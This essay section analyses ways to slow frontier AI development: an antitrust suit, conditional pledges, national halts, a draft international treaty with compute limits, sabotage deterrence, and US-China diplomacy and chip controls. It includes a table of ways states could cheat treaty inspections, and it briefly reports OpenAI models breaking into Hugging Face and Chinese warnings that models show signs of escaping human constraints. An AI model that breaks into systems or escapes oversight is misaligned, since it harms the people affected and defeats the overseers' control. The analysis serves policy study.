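Huamani reports that on 18 September, six days after the endorsements, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI business is now known. They sued on behalf of paying customers across the United States, in the first test of these ideas. They claim that the companies agreed to slow development and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. They cite the exchange of 12 September as evidence, and the July employee statement as a sign that coordination had begun earlier.

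The plaintiffs have to show that the companies made an agreement. Three executives publicly agreeing with an essay by a fourth is weak evidence of one, especially as their reported replies named no pace, date or penalty. But if a court accepted that evidence, companies would have reason to fear publicly promising to slow down if their rivals did, because a rival's reply could look like acceptance of an offer.

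The plaintiffs' lawyer, Nick Rowley, also makes a serious argument against leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies. A private deal could easily serve its members better than the public. Alaga and Schuett likewise wanted democratic institutions involved in any pause.

### What the government could approve, and what needs no approval

Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Such a waiver would let companies discuss tests and incidents more freely, but it would not allow them to agree to limit how fast they develop AI. If it only committed federal agencies not to sue, customers and state attorneys general could still sue the companies.

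The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have been reviewing their guidance on collaboration between competitors. They could specify when a safety pause should be judged under the rule of reason instead of being treated as automatically illegal. This would reduce the legal risk of a pause, but courts could still disagree.

An act of Congress would be more secure. It could exempt a narrowly defined pause from antitrust law, or order every developer to stop when a model crosses a danger threshold. Such an order would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. The politics are unfavourable, though. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, since they could use it to collude. The European Union also bans agreements that restrict competition, so American approval alone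 would not protect companies that also sell there.

Companies can still do a good deal without an exemption:

- Each can decide alone to slow down, and can publish the tests that would make it do so.
- Each can disclose dangerous capabilities and share safety methods, as long as it avoids commercial secrets and doesn't discuss plans to pause with its rivals.
- Each can let outside evaluators in and publish what they find.
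- They can jointly ask the government for rules or for an exemption. The plaintiffs in the September lawsuit say that they don't object to this, or to a company slowing down by itself.

Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work on safety. The same is true of everything on this list, but a binding limit negotiated among rivals would need an exemption or a law first.

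### A pledge that waits for every signature

If companies are each waiting for the others to slow down first, a conditional pledge could break the deadlock. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes one for individual researchers. They would promise to stop advancing AI capabilities for a set number of months, by taking leave, walking out or working only on safety, once enough of their colleagues had made the same promise. A website would publish the number of pledges at each laboratory but keep researchers' names secret until the pledge took effect.

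An agreement among companies might commit Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI to half their normal pace of development from the day the last of the four signs. Suppose each company values a joint slowdown at 4 and the present race at 0, and loses 6 if it slows down while any of the others races. Suppose also that each company thinks each of the other three is 80% likely to sign, independently of one another. The chance that all three sign is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

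| What a company does | If the other three sign (51%) | If any of them refuses (49%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows down without waiting | 4 | −6 | −0.9 |
| Signs the conditional pledge | 4 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Refuses to sign | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Slowing down without waiting for the others is worthwhile only if they are more than 60% likely to join. Signing the pledge is worthwhile at almost any probability, because a company that signs early keeps racing until everyone else has signed. Even if signing annoyed investors and reduced the company's payoff by 0.1, it would be worthwhile whenever the chance of full agreement was above 2.5%. The last company can't benefit from the others' restraint by staying out, because they won't slow down until it signs.

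Any one of the four companies can block the pledge. If xAI thinks the danger is small or expects to win the race, it will refuse, and the other three will keep racing even if they were willing to sign. xAI could also hold out for a concession, such as access to the leading companies' safety methods or computing power.

The other companies could drop xAI from the list. Using the same invented risks as in the three-developer example, four developers that each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe create a total risk of 34.4%. If all four cut their risk to 2%, the total falls to 7.8%. If only xAI stays at 10%, the total falls to 15.3%, less than half the original figure. xAI's risk would have to rise to about 30% to cancel the benefit of the other three companies' cuts.

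A rule that any three signatures are enough would be a mistake, however. Suppose three signatories would each get a payoff of 2, and the company left out would get 6 because it could overtake them. Every company would want to be the one left out, so all four might wait. Naming Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as required signatories would be better, because none of them could then gain by waiting for the other two.

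The length of time the three companies could keep their promise would depend on their lead. If xAI were six months behind and continued at full speed while the three worked at half speed, it would gain half a month on them every month and catch up after a year. The pledge could let them speed up again once xAI came within two months of them, which in this case would take eight months. They might accept this more readily than an open-ended promise, but xAI would know that it could end the slowdown by getting close enough.

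A pledge like this would be an explicit agreement between competitors to limit development, so the companies' lawyers would probably also insist on an antitrust exemption. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* also raises the question of whether Western researchers would still join if the pledge left out Chinese laboratories. Amodei's answer for companies is that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If that lead is six to nine months and Chinese developers continue at full speed, American companies could develop at half speed for 12 to 18 months before losing it.

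## Stopping by one state, by treaty and by threat

A government can order all of its companies to stop, even if they haven't agreed on a slowdown. Developers in other countries would carry on, though, so a state that stops alone risks losing its lead without making the world much safer. It can try to bind other states with a treaty, or threaten to sabotage any foreign project that goes too far.

### What a law can do that a company can't

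When one company pauses, its researchers can resign and do the same work at a rival. Under a national halt, they would have to go abroad or break the law to continue it. A government can also search offices, demand documents and prosecute managers who lie about a training run, so companies don't have to trust one another to comply.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is giving his own views, is comparatively optimistic about national regulation. He argues that one of a state's main jobs is to solve coordination problems that private actors won't. He would make it illegal to proceed with dangerous AI unless a neutral third party certified that the developer had met clear safety standards. He thinks developers' safety cases should be at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, far more detailed than what AI companies must provide now.

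A national law can still leave gaps. Legislators might exempt the government's own military projects, which would then be the most advanced in the country. An American company could also train its next model in a foreign data centre, unless the law also covered its training abroad.

### Spending the national lead

Carlsmith distinguishes between "burning a lead", which means slowing down without falling behind, and dropping out of the race. A long American halt would begin by burning the country's lead and would amount to dropping out once a foreign developer caught up. Until then, nobody would be training models beyond the American frontier. A pause by a single company could not achieve this.

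*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. The estimates from 2026 are similar, at six to nine months. In September, President Trump put the lead at roughly a year, according to *Trump AI Safety Fears Dismissed Over China Race* (Mills, 2026). But *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (周, 2026), a Chinese commentary, argues that the gap keeps narrowing, citing Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3, which Artificial Analysis ranked fourth of 189 models in July. Such rankings cover only released models, and American companies were holding back stronger ones at the time.

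Many people who fear advanced AI still oppose stopping now, because a country that halts alone uses up part of its lead. They would rather keep that lead until AI can do most AI research, when an extra month of safety work might matter more. If the United States leads its nearest rival by eight months and both otherwise advance at the same pace, a six-month halt now leaves two months for later.

The halt shrinks the lead more if automated research is making American developers faster. If they advance at 1.5 times the Chinese pace, the lead grows from eight months to 14 in a year, measured in months of Chinese progress. If the year begins with a six-month halt, the lead at the end is five months, nine less than without the halt.

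Halting alone could also make the outcome more dangerous. In an illustration by Carlsmith, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. On these numbers, a halt that only hands the lead to the rival would raise the risk by ten percentage points, while a joint slowdown would lower it by 40. The ten-point increase depends on the belief that the rival would be less careful, and each government will find that easy to believe about the other.

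One reply to the argument for saving the lead is that the lead may shrink anyway. If Chinese developers advanced at 1.5 times the American pace, an eight-month lead would shrink to four months after a year even without a halt. A six-month halt would then reduce the lead by only four months, though that would eliminate it.

Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict when AI will become dangerous, so a government that waits for the right moment may miss it. They also want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards governments would have to control how people run that model as well as how companies train the next one, which would take much more intrusive inspections.

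The argument also assumes that the government will eventually use its lead for safety work. If it intends to race to the end, a longer lead provides no extra time for that work, although it might still relieve some pressure to cut corners.

The dispute may not matter for measures milder than a halt. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules would affect the race so little that "even the sign is uncertain". For example, rules that took up 2% of American developers' time would set them back about a week each year. This is a good answer to people who oppose safety tests because of China, but it doesn't support stopping altogether.

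### The draft treaty of November 2025

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think only a worldwide halt would be enough. Their draft agreement would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing AI. The United States and China would lead it through an executive council, which could later admit other states.

The draft's main limit is on the computation used to train a model, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Developers could train freely below 10^22 FLOP, would need approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and would be prohibited from training above 10^24. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already well behind the frontier in 2026, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the upper limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

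To enforce the limit, governments would locate existing AI chips, move them into monitored facilities and track new ones from the factory. Outside those facilities, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them would reach the lower threshold in about a week and the upper one in two years.

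Limits on computation would become less effective if researchers kept finding better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After three years, a run of 10^24 FLOP could therefore produce a model that would take 27 times as much computation today. A single discovery can also bring several years' progress at once. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

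The draft therefore also bans some research, including work on more capable general AI and work that would make cheating harder to detect. It allows specialised uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is "normally a bad idea", but see no other way to make a limit on computation last.

### States outside the treaty

Scher and colleagues estimate that an agreement between only the United States and China would leave perhaps a couple of years before a developer elsewhere caught up. They expect most countries to join if the two leading powers do, partly in return for security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

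The members would deny AI chips and chip-making equipment to states that refused to join. If one of those states began working towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and then escalate to other ways of disrupting the project. The draft would therefore restrain some countries that had never consented to it. Scher and colleagues justify this by arguing that a superintelligence built outside the treaty could kill people everywhere, including in member states.

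### Which cheating inspectors could detect

Scher and colleagues do not rate their methods of detection one by one, but their account suggests roughly the following.

| Way of cheating | How inspectors would look for it | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Building a large secret data centre | Chip deliveries, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers | Good |
| Diverting new chips | Tracking at the few factories that make them | Good |
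| Training a model while claiming only to run an old one | Physical access to the chips, later devices built into them | Fairly good |
| Hiding chips bought before the treaty | Sales records, surprise inspections, informants | Uncertain |
| Spreading chips over many small sites | The same methods | Poor for each site, better for the whole network |
| Doing forbidden research in a small team | Interviews, intelligence, whistleblowers | Poor |
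| Finding a way to superintelligence that needs few chips | Monitoring researchers | Poor |

A hundred hidden clusters of 16 chips each would cost about $50 million. They would reach 10^24 FLOP in a week if they could work together as well as a single data centre, but slow connections between the sites would make this take longer. Buying and running 1,600 chips in secret would also involve many people, any of whom might reveal the project. Research is easier to hide because it can take place in a few people's heads. But only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so intelligence agencies could watch for experts who stop publishing or change jobs.

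Verification can't stop a state that cheats openly. A government could expel the inspectors and start training in a data centre it had honestly declared. With 100,000 H100s, it would pass the limit in under three hours and reach 100 times that limit in 12 days. Other states would know at once but have only days to respond. Likewise, in the repeated games described earlier, the threat of retaliation fails if a defector can win before the others react.

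Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips and their factories, which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They preferred to keep the chips so that people could go on using AI. This makes their draft easier for governments to accept, but the draft depends on members being ready to act very quickly against a powerful state.

Progress in 2026 has made the task harder. The draft concentrates on training because Scher and colleagues wanted to halt before AI could automate much of AI research. A year later, Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for automated research. A treaty signed now would probably also have to control how developers run their existing models, because those models could otherwise keep looking for better algorithms in approved data centres. It could not recall Kimi K3 or other models whose weights people have already downloaded.

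### What the treaty would cost

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would hurt industry and financial markets, risk leaking secrets through inspections, and mean giving up useful AI and the American lead. The lead might be lost gradually, because a ban on large training runs would leave American companies with the best existing models.

Governments could also misuse the power to watch researchers and control data centres. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because if a private company built superintelligence, between one and ten people might control it. Carlsmith still worries that many forms of international restraint would concentrate power over AI. A council that can only forbid training poses less of this risk than one that also builds advanced AI. But the draft suggests that its restrictions might end once a cautious, globally monitored development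 project existed, and whoever ran that project would have enormous power.

Carlsmith also points out that a halt meant to give people time for safety research has to permit that research. Strict limits on experiments with capable models might prevent some of the work needed to make it safe to resume, but loose limits would let cheats claim to be doing safety research, because the same experiment can often teach a researcher how to make a model both safer and more capable.

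Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the halt only after researchers have spent years successfully solving alignment problems, among other conditions. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

### Deterrence by sabotage

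In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of restraint that doesn't need a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed Scale AI at the time. They argue that a state should expect its rivals to sabotage any attempt to dominate the world with superintelligence, and so should not make one. They call this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

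A state that saw a rival making such an attempt could begin by spying on the project and secretly sabotaging its training runs. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks on the data centre or its power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'* reports the paper's warning that an American bid for exclusive control could provoke fierce Chinese retaliation. The three write that a crash programme "assumes that rivals will acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide".

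The threat works without an agreement because each state would have its own reason to carry it out. A government that expects to be dominated or killed by a rival's superintelligence may prefer the risks of attacking. It doesn't have to trust the rival, and neither side has to admit inspectors. Sabotage could even make it safer for a state to pause alone, by stopping a rival from overtaking it.

Critics think the arrangement would be much less stable than nuclear deterrence. A missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else, but a training run for a superintelligence might look just like one for next year's commercial model. If a rival's successful bid for dominance would do a state 100 units of harm, and sabotage always works but brings retaliation that does 10 units, the state should attack whenever it thinks the chance of a real bid is above 10%. At 15%, it would attack a project that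 is probably harmless.

If the loss from retaliation would be 60, the state should wait until it is more than 60% sure. Waiting would reduce mistakes but also make its threat less credible, and the rival might already have won by the time the state was sure. States are therefore more likely to sabotage harmless projects when they expect mild retaliation, while the threat of sabotage may not deter dangerous projects if retaliation would be severe.

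Attempts to protect a project could make matters worse. A state that fears sabotage can bury its data centres, scatter them and keep spare copies of its models. An attack would then do less damage and the project would be harder to monitor, so rivals would have a reason to strike early. If the decisive advance came from a better algorithm, there might be no new building or power line for them to notice.

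Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make their threats clear in advance and to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Carlsmith mentions that states could cooperate by building data centres that are open to attack if an agreement breaks down. Both ideas would help, but they need some of the communication and trust that deterrence was supposed to work without.

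Sabotage also threatens only a state that tries to get far ahead. If the United States and China advanced side by side, neither might see the other as bidding for dominance, and both could end up with AI they can't control. The draft treaty handles this better because it limits everyone's training. It still ultimately relies on a threat of force, but inspectors would give members much better evidence before they acted.

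### Where the American and Chinese governments stand

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has proposed a halt. Before meeting President Xi in Washington in September 2026, President Trump wrote that "super intelligence", his new term for AI, would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is" (The News International, *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi*, 2026). After the summit he compared fears about AI to "hoaxes" such as global warming and rejected working with China on the technology, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

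The two governments had nevertheless held their first dialogue on AI shortly before the summit, during trade negotiations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reports that at the summit they agreed to continue the dialogue, with the next exchange due in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs.

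The two sides even use different names for the talks, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Xinhua calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The incident channel could still be useful. If an American model broke into Chinese computers by accident, as OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Washington could explain this before Beijing treated it as an attack.

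The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Trump sounded more cautious the next day, when he said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" and said of superintelligence that "it may be too super" (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). China's official record of the meeting adds little detail.

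Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This limits how armed forces use AI, but both countries could observe it fully and still train models as fast as they liked. Bessent added that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

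Chinese official writing expresses more alarm about losing control of AI. On 16 November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青, 2026), an essay on the problems of governing AI worldwide. It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop unexpected goals and might even threaten human survival. It says that no single country can contain such risks. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

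The journal's website repeated the warning on 27 November in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (求是网, 2026), so its editors evidently stood by the passage. But the essay doesn't call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. In July, after the Hugging Face break-in, 钟 (2026) argued on the same website, in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, that the right response was to speed up governance, and by no means to refuse to develop AI.

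A companion extract, 求是网's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), proposes safety red lines and human control over AI. It calls for countries to build trust first through less sensitive work, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. It also firmly affirms each country's right to choose how it governs AI, which would be hard to reconcile with the foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres that the draft treaty depends on.

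Chinese developers may see less reason to stop than *Qiushi*'s warning suggests. jacquesthibs has the impression that they now take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence. Zhipu, a leading Chinese company, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". In a stag hunt, each side holds back only if it believes building alone would be too dangerous, and that belief is not yet common enough in either country to support a halt.

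### Chips as a way to restrain others

The United States can slow Chinese developers without their consent by denying them chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, using machines from the Dutch company ASML, so a handful of governments can decide who gets the chips. In late 2026 Nvidia's second-tier H200 was the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence. AsiaOne reports that on 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules further, including for overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

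A chip shortage tends to delay a developer rather than stop it. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a developer with a tenth as many chips as its rival could match the rival's model about two years later. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has received about seven times as much AI computing power as China since 2022. By the same reasoning, the United States should lead by about 1.8 years, but most estimates of its actual lead are much shorter. Chinese developers may be using their chips more efficiently, concentrating them on fewer projects or learning from American models.

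China is also trying to make its own chips. Bessent said it had ordered few H200s because of this, and guessed that its chip makers were "probably many years behind". If so, the United States will keep its leverage for some time, but if they are closer than he thinks, each new restriction will give Chinese companies another reason to buy from domestic suppliers, until American controls have little effect.

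An analysis from Brookings, an American research organisation, supported looser controls, arguing that strict ones might not work and would shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. It assumed that AI progress had plateaued, which the advances of 2026 have disproved. Its point about lost sales doesn't depend on that assumption, but even a few months' delay is worth more when AI improves faster.

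Export controls can lengthen the lead that an American pause would use up, but they also make a treaty harder to reach. The *Qiushi* essay blames repeated unilateral controls for the distrust that prevents cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. If China joined a treaty, the controls would work much better against third countries because Chinese chip makers would enforce them too.

Control of the supply chain also gives the countries that hold it no way to restrain their own AI development. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments could in principle withhold machines and chips from American developers, but both depend on the United States for their defence. The United States is therefore the hardest country for others to slow, as well as the one with the most power over their AI development.
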